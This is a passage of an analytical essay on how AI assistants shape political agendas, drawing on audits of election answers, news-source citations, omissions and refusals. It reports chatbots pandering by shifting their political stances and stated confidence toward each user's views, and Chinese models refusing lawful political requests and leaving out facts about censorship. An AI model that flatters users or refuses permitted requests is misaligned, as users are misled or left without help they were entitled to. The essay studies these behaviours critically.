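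### Answers that adapt to the person asking

Evidence that personal details alter political answers dates from at least the 2024 US presidential campaign. Researchers at MIT put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November of that year and collected more than 16 million answers. Kulp (2025) reported in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" tended to sway the answers, by amounts that varied across models. Companies have since replaced those models, so the study is best read as a record of how models behaved in 2024.

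More recent audits have let users reveal their politics indirectly. For *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used a language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to play users in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok in January and February 2026. They wrote five political personas, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and three tones: confrontational, curious and sympathetic. The simulated users discussed immigration, vaccines and elections, and the team repeated the procedure 100 times to separate consistent differences from chance.

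The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, according to *AI Pandering*. They also recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect appeared early in the conversations and was strongest for the most extreme personas. If an assistant expresses more confidence in a fact to one user than to another, it has changed a value in the weighted sum as well as a weight. Recommending different sources could also affect which issues users encounter after the chat.

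The percentages poorly predict what happens after an ordinary question. Bisbee and colleagues instructed their simulated users to convince the chatbot and to end the conversation once they had succeeded or decided that they never would. Few people who ask about a housing bill are trying to change the assistant's position. The study also appeared as a preprint, before peer review.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) made the conversations more like everyday use. He ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers, randomly assigning the user's political identity. Each scripted user first revealed that identity through small talk, then asked a question and twice pressed for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

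He describes each system's behaviour as a policy,

π(e, s, τ | u, t)

where t is the topic and u is the political identity that the system infers from the conversation. Given those two, the policy determines engagement, e, which is whether the system takes a position at all. It also determines the stance, s, and what Timoneda calls transmission, τ, which is whatever an answer conveys without stating a position, for example through the way it words a refusal. The notation fits the question of who sets the topic rather well. A user supplies t and some of the evidence for u, but the developer's training and rules produce π.

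The systems' policies on abortion differed sharply. OpenAI's system engaged with all users and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, though it did not adopt their views. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. All the systems agreed with the user about pizza, which suggests that they can do so and that their restraint on political subjects is the developers' choice. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user.

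Models accommodate users partly because developers train them on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Agreement may also strengthen a priority the user already holds. If the resident complains about rents and the assistant replies that housing is the state's most urgent problem, she may take the reply as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects what she typed. This would be a version of agenda cueing in which the cue comes from the audience. The effect is only an inference from these audits, which measured stances and agreement, not how real users rank issues.

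### Whether adaptation weakens steering or hides it

On an optimistic reading, an assistant that adapts its answers to each user protects the public from uniform influence. A slanted newspaper pushes all its readers the same way, but an assistant that agrees with everyone pushes them in many directions, so much of the effect cancels out across the population. On a pessimistic reading, adaptation makes steering harder to see, because users receive different answers and have no common text to point to.

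Both can be true at once. Let S be how far an answer leans towards the housing bill and u how far the user already leans towards it. A simple model of an adaptive assistant is

S = c + ku

where k is the strength of the adaptation and c is a lean that all users' answers share. Suppose that c is 0.5 and k is 1. A supporter at +2 gets an answer at +2.5, while an opponent at −2 gets one at −1.5. If supporters and opponents are equally numerous and equally committed, the average answer is at +0.5, exactly as it would be if the assistant did not adapt at all.

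In this example, each user reads an answer half a point more favourable to the bill than her own view. The opponent is unlikely to complain of bias, since her answer still leans against the bill. Without adaptation, she would have received an answer at +0.5 and might have noticed that it favoured the other side. Adaptation can therefore hide a lean that all the answers share from the people whose views that lean is most likely to change.

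The effects do not cancel out if the assistant adapts more to one side than the other. An assistant with no lean common to all users might match supporters at +2 and give opponents a neutral answer at 0, which makes the average +1. Grok's treatment of abortion resembles this case. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. He warns that a single score for political bias can miss such a change between versions.

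Evidence from European elections suggests that chatbots can give similar answers to many different questions. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two established voting-advice tools, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, regardless of the user's question or instruction. One chatbot did so in over 80% of cases. The PVV is on the radical right and GroenLinks-PvdA is on the left, so the chatbots largely narrowed a choice among many parties to two, without all favouring one side.

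This is consistent with the finding from Norway that chatbots spread their attention evenly, because an assistant can describe every party at similar length and still recommend the same few when a user asks for a match. In Sweden, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that the output of six chatbots tended to converge towards the positions of the Social Democrats, the largest party. Its discussion also suggests that chatbots will not challenge voters' own positions. Both could be true if the chatbots lean the same way when they know little about a user, then accommodate her views once she reveals them.

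The optimistic reading is more convincing for accidental influence, when a developer has no particular aim and k is large compared with c. It gives little reassurance about someone who deliberately adds a small shared lean. Unlike readers of the same front page, two neighbours who compare their chats will find different answers and have no way to tell why they differ. To estimate the shared lean and the adaptation separately, outsiders need to assign identities at random and ask the system the same questions many times, as Timoneda did.

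### When the assistant raises the subject

The objection that users choose the topic is much weaker when the assistant brings up a subject itself, as it can at the end of an ordinary answer. If a resident asks about a housing bill and the assistant explains it, then offers to compare the candidates' records on crime, she can decline. But crime is now the easiest subject to discuss next, because she only has to type "yes", while any other subject requires her to think of a question.

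Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, recorded several questions that ChatGPT asked while they were trying to make it store their test users' opinions. Repeating the opinions up to ten times had no effect, so they discussed each one at length. During a conversation about abortion, ChatGPT asked what might make such discussions more widespread. The researchers, playing the user, replied that people should learn about the subject through real cases. ChatGPT then stored a note that the user strongly supported abortion rights and advocated education about reproductive rights. The researchers had not set out to convey the point about education, which came up only after ChatGPT's question.

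Something similar happened with vaccination. ChatGPT asked where people should get information about it, suggested schools, doctors and social media, and saved the reply. The researchers had wanted it to record support for vaccines, but the saved note was about how to share information. A follow-up question can therefore influence the profile that affects later answers. Someone who read the profile afterwards would see the user's apparent interests but not who first raised them.

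The same researchers then tested whether stored opinions altered answers on other subjects. They compared GPT-4o's answers to a persona with typically Republican views, one with typically Democratic views and one with no stated views. They gave GPT-4o the political personas' positions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, either through memory or through custom instructions that users write themselves. They asked eight questions that were not directly about those subjects. Answers to the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic persona favoured "democracy" and "global". Memory and custom instructions worked similarly.

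These differences concern priorities more directly than the audits of agreement do, but the evidence is thin. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu used only three accounts and interpreted the answers by hand, and ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. The larger Princeton study of memory found only a slight effect on partisan slant. The two results are compatible, because an answer that discusses the economy and one that discusses democracy could receive the same partisan score.

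Memory also affects how far Geiß's reassuring result applies. He found that conventional questions, which most people seem to ask, led to much the same issues as the news. But if the assistant remembers that the resident is a nurse, it may answer her general question about the election as if she had mentioned her job. She would then get issues tailored to her without asking for them, and an audit that used a fresh account would miss this.

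Daily briefings would give the assistant more control over the topic, because it would choose the subjects before the user typed anything. A resident who received one every morning could see the same issue raised for weeks, which a single answer cannot do. If the briefings drew on her past questions, she would have some part in the selection, but the assistant would still supply the repetition. One question about rents in March might lead to housing items throughout April, and by May she might regard housing as the state's main problem.

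Voice assistants are the closest available comparison, since people can ask them for the news without naming a subject. *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, a Dutch study, notes that most users do not customise their sources and leave the selection to the algorithm. Users' location and language also affect the selection, which may be why people who got news this way agreed less about the country's main issues. However, the survey did not record what each person heard, and it dates from October 2021, before the current generation of chatbots.

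### Treating the person and the system as one agenda-setter

Given this mixture of influences, some researchers question whether it makes sense to look for a single source. "The agenda game" (2026), by Spiro Kiousis, Josh Anderson, Phillip Arceneaux and Qiuyue Cho-Li, proposes treating a person and an AI system as a combined entity that affects the salience of topics, their attributes and the associations between them. They argue that AI "troubles the core concept of the actor", as quoted in the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Use of AI as an integrated entity can help achieve communication goals* (2026). The journal that published the essay, *Communication and Change*, had earlier invited work on conversational agents as new agenda-setters, according to ISPR's *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Theory in the Age of AI*. The essay instead treats the person and the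 AI system together as the agenda-setter.

The idea works best when people use AI to communicate with others. If a campaign manager and an assistant draft a speech together, voters hear one message and have little reason to care who suggested which line. In a private conversation, the resident is also the audience, so saying that the pair sets her agenda partly means that she influences herself. That is true, but it does not establish how much the assistant contributed.

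A simple experiment could show when it is useful to treat the user and the assistant as a single unit. Researchers would ask two assistants two versions of a question and measure what share of each answer was about health care.

| Question | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Which issues matter in this election? | 20% | 20% |
| I'm a nurse. Which issues matter in this election? | 30% | 60% |

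Mentioning her job adds 10 percentage points with assistant A and 40 with assistant B, so the increase depends on both the user's words and the assistant. The proposal by Kiousis and his colleagues captures this interaction well. An audit that used only the first question would show no difference between the two assistants.

Responsibility is easier to divide than the effect. The nurse typed the same words to both assistants, so the extra 30 points with assistant B come from differences between the systems. She could avoid the extra points by not mentioning her job, if she knew it mattered, but only the developer or operator could change how the assistant responds to every nurse who mentions it.

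## How news outlets and assistants shape each other's agendas

When an assistant searches the web to answer a voter's question about an election, it often builds its answer from published news articles. Journalists can in turn ask an assistant what is worth covering. News organisations influenced one another long before AI assistants existed, and Warren Breed observed in 1955 that junior newspapers tended to follow the lead of senior ones. Researchers call this influence intermedia agenda-setting, and the methods they use to study it among news outlets would also work for assistants.

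### Telling leaders from followers

Researchers test whether outlets share an agenda by comparing how much coverage they give each topic. In *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected homepage headlines that named a presidential candidate between July and November of each year, from 443 news sites for 2016 and 805 for 2020. A program sorted the headlines into topics such as health care, the economy and each candidate's controversies. The researchers then correlated the topics' shares of coverage between high- and low-credibility sites, and between left- and right-leaning ones.

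The topic correlations were above 0.8 in both 2016 and 2020. The correlations for individual keywords were about as high in 2016 but had fallen by an average of 0.35 by 2020, when they averaged 0.54 for headlines about Trump and 0.60 for headlines about Biden. For example, both high- and low-credibility sites covered Trump's controversies in 2020, but high-credibility sites paid more attention to his family and low-credibility sites to a supposed "deep state" conspiracy. The topic correlations may exaggerate the agreement a little, because large topics dominate this kind of calculation and one of the largest was government and the campaign itself.

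A correlation cannot show who followed whom, so Chen and colleagues used time lags to infer direction. Let Hₜ be the share of high-credibility sites' headlines about a candidate that concern health care on day t, and Lₜ the same share for low-credibility sites. With a lag of one day, the test is

Lₜ = a + bLₜ₋₁ + cHₜ₋₁ + error

The high-credibility sites lead if yesterday's H improves the forecast of today's L beyond what yesterday's L can predict, so that c differs reliably from zero. The researchers ran this check, called a Granger test, in both directions on the daily changes in each share, with lags of one to five days. Of the ten most common topics in each year, high-credibility sites led on an average of 5.5 for the Republican candidate and three for the Democrat. For the Democrat, the number of such topics fell from four in 2016 to two in 2020. Low-credibility sites did not persistently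 lead on any topic.

A Granger test can make an outlet look influential when it is only faster. If a court issues a ruling on Monday, a well-staffed newspaper might cover it on Tuesday and a small website on Wednesday. The newspaper will appear to lead even if nobody at the website reads it. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their results as suggestive. The results do fit some earlier work. The two studies that Conway, Tsetsi and colleagues (2022) set out to replicate found that newspapers led the candidates' Twitter feeds in the 2012 and 2016 nomination contests.

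### Free archives, licences and blocks

Developers train their models partly on the news articles they can obtain, which probably favours publishers with large free archives. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026) uses this to explain why assistants so often cite Al Jazeera, which has more than a million free articles online. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing which articles the developers used.

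Licences give a developer access to articles that are not free. Under OpenAI's 2023 agreement with the German publisher Axel Springer, ChatGPT can summarise stories from Politico, Business Insider, Bild and Welt, including stories normally limited to subscribers. Each summary names the publication and links to the full article, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

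Other publishers keep assistants out by listing unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. This may affect which sources assistants cite. Researchers in Sweden asked Microsoft Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish, and Traditional and Simplified Chinese. Karlstad University's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025) reports that Copilot relied disproportionately on British and American media in all five languages. Its Swedish answers cited none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, although these had covered the election. The researchers attribute this to the publishers' decision to block crawlers.

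The Swedish answers still covered the election, using Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations. When a publisher blocks an assistant, the assistant therefore still covers the subject, but the publisher gives up its influence over which aspects the answers emphasise.

In Britain, ChatGPT seems to draw more on outlets that license their content and less on those that block AI companies. *Revealed*, an analysis by the think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT used the Guardian, which has a licensing agreement, as a source for 58% of its answers. It used the Telegraph for 4%, GB News for 3%, and the BBC, which has tried to block AI companies, less often than GB News. Yet the BBC was the most prominent British news source in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which used it for 52.5% of news queries.

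### Which publishers the assistants cite

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared three models with Google News. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics. Google News linked to an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 11.1 for GPT-4o-Mini, 13.1 for Claude and 15.2 for Gemini. The difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant (p = .093).

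According to the paper's abstract, the models also spread attention less evenly than Google News, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o-Mini. That model also gave 68 outlets with known OpenAI partnerships more links and higher positions than the other systems did. When the researchers repeated the test with descriptions of the user's age, sex, wealth and politics, the choice of outlets did not change significantly. In this case, the choice seems to depend much more on the system than on the user.

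Minici and colleagues reached the models through programming interfaces (APIs), which companies use to build AI into their own products. Most people use ChatGPT through its website or app, where the sources can be very different. In the preprint *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research compared the website with the API. Over five weeks, they collected more than 24,000 answers to questions about news in German-speaking countries.

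According to The Decoder, Axel Springer's Welt and Bild received about 13% of all references on the website but only 2% through the API. Welt ranked first on the website and 61st through the API. An auditor using only the API would have concluded that Axel Springer's outlets were rarely referenced. Public broadcasters received 34.6% of references on the website and 12.2% through the API, where answers cited encyclopedias and obscure sites more often. Asking the website for a broad mix of sources nearly doubled the number of sites it listed, but some of the additions were hyper-partisan and a few did not exist.

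Welt was still well ahead in May 2026, when the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation put 675 news requests to five systems on five consecutive weekdays. Neuhann reported in *Blackbox KI-Sprachmodelle* that ChatGPT cited Welt more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined. *How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, an account of the study by the German PR agency Fink & Fuchs, lists Tagesschau as the most cited outlet for Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, ZDFheute for Claude and Deutschlandfunk for Gemini. All three outlets belong to public broadcasters and are free to read.

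Vivien Benert, who led the Agora study, attributes Welt's position to its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI told Neuhann that it chooses sources only for their usefulness and relevance. The Hamburg results make OpenAI's explanation harder to accept as complete, because Welt's articles were the same whether ChatGPT's answers came through the website or the API. But the website and the API could use different search systems for reasons unrelated to any licence. A better test would compare a publisher's share of citations just before and after its licence begins.

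Other counts give quite different impressions. Watson's *KI-Chatbots und Nachrichten* reports Agora's finding that 53% of ChatGPT's journalistic sources were conservative or right-wing. Junge Freiheit's *Die KI-Chatbots werden links* describes a commercial analysis of 3,750 answers from late 2025 in which Welt ranked 11th and no conservative outlet reached the top ten. The analysis pooled answers from five systems, including Grok, to questions about culture and sport as well as politics. Junge Freiheit, a right-wing newspaper, also has an interest in showing that chatbots lean left.

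Siskind's figures also come from an interested party, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which campaigns against the influence of America's adversaries. She reports that 57% of answers about three international conflicts cited "state-aligned propaganda". The foundation's own experts decided which outlets to put in that category and included Al Jazeera, which appeared in 52% of answers. Without Al Jazeera, the total could be from 5% to 57%, depending on how many of those answers also cited another outlet on the list. Agora's narrower measure, which is less open to dispute, counted links to the Pravda network, a group of sites that spread Russian disinformation. Claude linked to the network seven times, which was under 1% of its roughly 900 citations, though nothing in the answers distinguished these links from links to journalism.

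### The effective number of sources

Counting the outlets an assistant cites can be misleading if most of them appear only once. A better measure is the effective number of sources,

N = 1 / Σpᵢ²

where pᵢ is outlet i's share of the citations. The sum of squares, known as the Herfindahl index, is the chance that two citations picked at random go to the same outlet. N is the number of equally cited outlets that would give the same chance.

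| Shares of citations | Outlets cited | Σp² | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 3 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Ten shares of 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |
| One share of 0.55, nine of 0.05 | 10 | 0.325 | 3.1 |

The answers in the last two rows cite the same number of outlets, but someone who reads the answers in the last row will mostly encounter a single outlet.

In the Agora study, ChatGPT cited 120 domains a total of 777 times. Fink & Fuchs reports 382 citations for Welt, but it is not entirely clear whether all of them came from ChatGPT. If they did, Welt's share was 49%, and ChatGPT's effective number of sources was at most about 4.1, the value if the other 119 domains had equal shares.

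A household that took one newspaper in 1968 had an effective number of one, at least for print, so four is not alarming by comparison. But that household had chosen its newspaper and knew roughly what its politics were, whereas a ChatGPT user has not chosen Welt. Benert objects that ChatGPT users aren't told about the partnership, though she has no objection to the partnership itself.

The measure also counts every outlet as a separate source. If ten sites print the same agency report about the housing bill, an answer that cites all ten has an effective number of ten but contains only one selection of facts. Two answers based on different newspapers could also raise the same issues. In the 2020 headlines that Chen and colleagues studied, sites used very different keywords but covered largely the same topics.

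Overlap in what outlets cover may explain why Geiß found nearly the same emphasis on issues in chatbots and news media in Norway, even though source audits find that assistants choose publishers unevenly. If most outlets are covering housing, an assistant can rely on almost any of them and still give housing a high place. Its choice of outlet matters more for which aspect of housing the answer covers, such as rents or traffic. The audits cannot confirm this because they counted links and did not compare the issues and attributes in the answers.

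An answer's links are an imperfect guide to its contents. In the Copilot study, almost 40% of citations to professional news media credited the wrong source, contained factual errors or both. Siskind adds that the text of an answer is often more balanced than the sources it cites, so a user who follows the links may find a stronger slant there than in the answer.

Journalism is also a much smaller source for ordinary questions than for questions about news. It supplied 77% of ChatGPT's citations and 73% of Perplexity's in the Agora study, where the prompts requested the latest developments. But Everything-PR's *Who AI Cites* describes a dataset of 366,087 citations from a site where people compare AI search tools using their own questions. Only about 9% of those citations went to news sources. When the resident asks why her son's school is short of teachers, the answer may draw more on government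 pages and encyclopedias than on newspapers. An assistant would have more room to depart from the news agenda in answers like this than in a daily bulletin, but researchers have studied such answers less.

### From assistants back to the newsroom

A reporter covering the housing bill might ask an assistant for background, people to interview or a first draft. If the answer mentions rents first, she may interview tenants before traffic engineers. An editor could also ask the assistant to rank possible stories, which would give it a more direct role in setting the outlet's agenda.

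Kang, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Going with the Mainstream*, examined whose professional values an assistant might bring to news work. They gave GPT-4o questions from the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international survey about journalists' roles, standards of evidence and ethics, and compared its answers with those of journalists in the United States, Britain and Germany. GPT-4o's answers most resembled those of politically centrist, full-time journalists whose employers had a background in television. They were less like those of journalists who were right-leaning, worked part-time or had no degree.

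If many newsrooms relied on the same model to judge stories, their choices might become more alike, much as junior newspapers once followed senior ones. Kang and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4o's survey answers predict how it will perform in a newsroom, but they cite a 2023 test in which ChatGPT's ratings of the newsworthiness of scientific abstracts correlated highly with experts' ratings. An assistant that agrees with experienced editors would change little about what they cover, though it could help a small newsroom without a science editor make similar choices.

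Kang and colleagues write that journalists do not yet take generative AI for granted in their daily work. Neither their study nor the source audits measured whether assistants have changed which issues any outlet covers, and no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. A newspaper could measure this by giving an assistant's story suggestions to a randomly chosen half of its desks each week and comparing what the two halves publish. Surveys of how often journalists use AI would not show the effect, because a reporter may use AI every day to transcribe interviews without letting it influence her choice of subject.

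Assistants may also affect the press by taking its readers. taz's *Studie zu KI-Quellenauswahl* cites an estimate that Google's AI summaries reduce visits to German websites by 265 million clicks a month, or 6.6% of the clicks they would otherwise get from unpaid search results. German news sites have lost relatively few so far, apparently because Google shows fewer summaries for news. If the losses spread to news, outlets would have less money for reporting. A local paper that lays off its housing reporter, for example, will cover housing less, regardless of what assistants emphasise.

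### Writing to be cited

Publishers and publicists have begun to write for assistants as well as people, a practice they call generative engine optimisation. Fink & Fuchs tells its clients that organisations absent from credible news coverage are far less likely to appear in AI answers, and recommends that they invest in media relations. A property developers' association that followed this advice would pitch journalists more stories about the benefits of new housing, partly so that assistants would later repeat them. Assistants would then affect the news agenda even if no journalist used them.

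Much of the evidence behind such advice comes from companies that sell PR services. Muck Rack, which sells software to publicists, found that 27% of AI citations went to journalism and 24% to corporate blogs and content, according to MediaPost's *The AI Media Arena*. Muck Rack's later *2026 AI“阅读习惯”洞察报告* (2026) counted more than 25 million links and found that answers to questions about industry trends cited journalism more than twice as often as answers to how-to questions. The counts may well be accurate, but Muck Rack has a commercial reason to emphasise findings that make publicity seem valuable.

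None of these counts shows that writing for assistants increases citations. An organisation with a good publicist may also be large, newsworthy and already well covered, any of which could explain its citations. Siskind attributes Al Jazeera's prominence to optimisation, but she did not test this against her own simpler explanation, that its archive is large and free. A publisher could separate the two explanations by rewriting a random half of its articles for assistants and counting the citations to each half.

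### What happens if the influence runs both ways

Minici and colleagues warn that the narrowing they found could compound if newsrooms use language models to produce the articles that assistants later cite. A simple model shows when this would matter. Let E be the share of coverage that news outlets would give to housing if there were no assistants, N the share they actually give it, and A the share it gets in assistants' answers. Suppose that newsrooms take a fraction b of their agenda from assistants, and that assistants copy the news except for a departure of their own, δ:

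N = (1 − b)E + bA

A = N + δ

Solving the two equations gives

N = E + bδ/(1 − b)

A = E + δ/(1 − b)

If δ is zero, both N and A equal E, however much newsrooms rely on assistants. Assistants then only repeat to journalists what journalists had already decided to emphasise. They can still carry the news agenda, including anything publicists have added to it, to people who don't follow the news.

Suppose that assistants give housing a share of attention five percentage points higher than the news does. If newsrooms take a tenth of their agenda from assistants, housing's share rises by about 0.6 points in the news and 5.6 in the answers. If they take half, it rises by 5 points in the news and 10 in the answers. A resident who read both would find them in broad agreement about housing and might take each as confirmation of the other, even though the extra emphasis began with the assistants.

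Geiß's results suggest that δ is small for issues when people ask general questions about a campaign. It could be larger for the attributes of an issue, where the choice of publisher matters more. Watson reports that Gemini's sources in the Agora study were balanced overall, but that Gemini drew unusually often on conservative and right-wing outlets for climate questions.

An assistant's agenda can also differ from the news agenda because its sources are old. Benert told taz that many of the sources in the Agora study were out of date, even though the prompts had asked for current news. If an assistant keeps citing last month's articles about rents after the press has turned to a school strike, its answers give housing more weight than the news does, even though those articles were once part of the news agenda. To help distinguish this delay from cases in which the assistant picks up an issue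 before the press does, researchers could ask it the same questions every day and check whether the issue becomes more prominent in its answers before or after it does in the press, although coming first would not prove that the assistant influenced the coverage.

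## What leaving an issue out of an answer does

Agenda-cutting means leaving a story out of the news or putting it where few people will see it, whereas most research on agenda-setting starts from stories that the media published. Hektor Haarkötter, in *Agenda Cutting*, traces the term to Mallory Wober and Barrie Gunter's *Television and Social Control* (1988). Rita Colistra later drew attention to the public relations firms and advertisers that pressured newsrooms to drop stories. *Agenda Manipulation in a Platformized Attention Economy*, a call for papers that builds on her work, extends the term to online platforms, and to viewpoints as well as whole issues. In this broader sense, an answer about a housing bill cuts the agenda if it leaves out displaced tenants.

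Agenda-cutting can happen without anyone ordering it. Yosuke Buchmeier attributes agenda-cutting in Japanese media to self-censorship and "anticipatory obedience", according to DIJ Tokyo's summary of his research, *Journal article on agenda-cutting as a neglected media phenomenon* (2020). An AI developer could behave similarly by training a model to avoid a subject before any government or customer complains. Outsiders might be unable to distinguish the result from an accident of the training data, so it makes sense to define agenda-cutting by its effect on the answer and treat intention as a separate question.

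An issue can disappear from an answer in several ways. Suppose the resident asks an assistant about the main effects of the housing bill.

| Form of agenda-cutting | How it looks in the answer |
|---|---|
| Never raising the issue | The answer covers rents and traffic, and says nothing about tenants |
| Burying it | Tenants get half a sentence in the eighth of ten bullet points |
| Dropping it after first mention | The answer mentions tenants once, then leaves them out of its summary and all later replies |
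| Refusing to discuss it | The assistant declines to answer, or tells her to contact the housing office |

Newspapers have no close equivalent to refusal, because readers don't ask them questions. Dropping an issue also works differently in a conversation. If a newspaper runs one story about tenants and never returns to them, it has still published that story. But if a resident asks the assistant for a short version of its answer to send to her neighbours, that version may leave out tenants even though the original answer mentioned them.

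### The arithmetic of omission

Suppose the bill has five effects, worth +2, +1, −1, −2 and −3 to the resident, and she would weight them equally. If she judges the bill by the average of the effects she reads about, her view depends on which ones the answer includes.

| Effects in the answer | Average |
|---|---|
| All five | −0.6 |
| All except the −3 | 0 |
| All except the −2 and the −3 | +0.67 |
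| All except the +2 and the −2 | −1 |

Leaving out the worst effect turns a mild opponent into someone with no preference, and leaving out the two worst turns her into a supporter at +0.67, even if every statement she reads is true. Getting her to +0.67 by argument instead would mean raising the values of the five effects by 6.33 points in total, and some of the arguments needed would probably be easy to dispute.

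In the last row, dropping one benefit and one drawback of the same size makes her view of the bill worse, even though the omission seems fair. This happens because the −3 now counts for a third of the total instead of a fifth.

If the average of n equally weighted considerations is A, leaving out one with value v changes the average by

(A − v) / (n − 1)

Removing the −3 shifts the average by (−0.6 + 3) / 4 = 0.6. Removing the −1, which is already close to the average, shifts it by only 0.1. The shift also depends on the answer's length. If an answer listed 20 effects with the same average of −0.6, removing a −3 would change the average by about 0.13. A single omission can therefore make a short answer misleading, but it would take several to do the same to a long one.

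Burying a consideration has a smaller effect than omitting it. If the −3 gets half as much weight as each of the others, the average is −0.33. The calculation assumes that the resident has no other information and doesn't suspect that anything is missing.

### Which omissions count as slanted

Every answer leaves out nearly everything that is true about its subject. A 300-word reply about the housing bill will omit its drafting history, the cost of concrete and what happened after similar laws in Japan, and few people would object. An omission is slanted only relative to some standard of what the answer should have included.

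| Standard | The answer should include | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert list | What specialists consider important | Specialists may disagree, or share a blind spot |
| Rival sources | What most other sources mention | They may all omit the same thing |
| The user's interests | What would change this user's judgement | Someone has to know what matters to her |
| Symmetry | Equal coverage of each side or party | One side may have more, or stronger, points |

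These standards can conflict over a single answer. Suppose housing experts agree on the five effects above. The answer that leaves out the −3 lists two benefits and two drawbacks, which average zero, so it passes a symmetry test. But it fails the experts' test because it omits the bill's most important effect. The complete answer passes the experts' test but fails the symmetry test because it lists three drawbacks and only two benefits. A developer who trained a model to give equal numbers of points for and against could therefore cause the omission while trying to prevent bias.

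The user's interests are the best standard in principle, because they explain why an omission would matter to the reader. A tenant near the station needs to know about displacement, while a homeowner across town may care more about traffic. But an auditor who sends the same question from a blank account cannot apply this standard. Auditors more often compare rival sources, which requires no information about users.

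Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, identified omissions by comparing models with one another. They asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. If at least 80% of the models that gave a usable description accused someone of the same crime, such as genocide, the researchers counted it as an omission when another model left that crime out. They did the same for contributions to human rights and development. In English, the models agreed on at least one crime for 310 figures born in a group of developed countries, and GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them.

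This method is practical, but it works least well where people disagree most. The models' answers showed a consensus about crimes for only 9 of 57 figures born in China. Most of the models were Western, so a Russian or Chinese model might appear to omit something when its answer reflected a different view of what matters. Claude, Wenxiaoyan (from the Chinese company Baidu) and YandexGPT (from Russia) had relatively high omission rates, but their answers were also shorter, and shorter answers would leave out more even without any slant.

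Writing the standard down in advance doesn't remove the disagreement either. *Norway’s deadliest terrorist attack, through the eyes of AI chatbots* (Vatndal, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of nine chatbots with 208 prompts, each of which had its own written criterion. Two AI models graded the same answers against the same criteria, and their results differed by as much as 17 points. The companies behind the audit sell services against disinformation, but they had little reason to exaggerate a disagreement that reflects badly on their own method.

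### Questions about China

Most of the evidence concerns refusals, which are easier to count than omissions. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models developed in China and five developed elsewhere. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. With few exceptions, they asked each model every question 100 times, each time in a separate conversation.

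When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time. Seven of the nine models dated from 2023 and the other two from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

The study's controls are more useful than the rates. Pan and Xu set apart 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can look up on the search engine Baidu. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on these questions, so the Chinese models were probably not just worse or more cautious in general. All the models refused more often when asked in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and other models. The language of the training data therefore cannot account for the whole gap. Pan and Xu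 suspect that companies were complying with Chinese regulations, but acknowledge that their comparison cannot prove it.

The researchers also found omissions within answers. Asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government managed the internet lawfully to create a clean online space. Even with refusals excluded, the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average.

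In a more recent experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The table gives the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

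| Models developed in | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| United States | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Each group contained four models, including DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6 from China and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from the United States. Since the activity was the same in every version, general caution about politics cannot explain the difference. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of a government, and about a quarter of those that only expressed support, so they were avoiding more than criticism of the government. These were all requests for help with writing and organising, and a model that refused them might still answer a factual question about the same subject.

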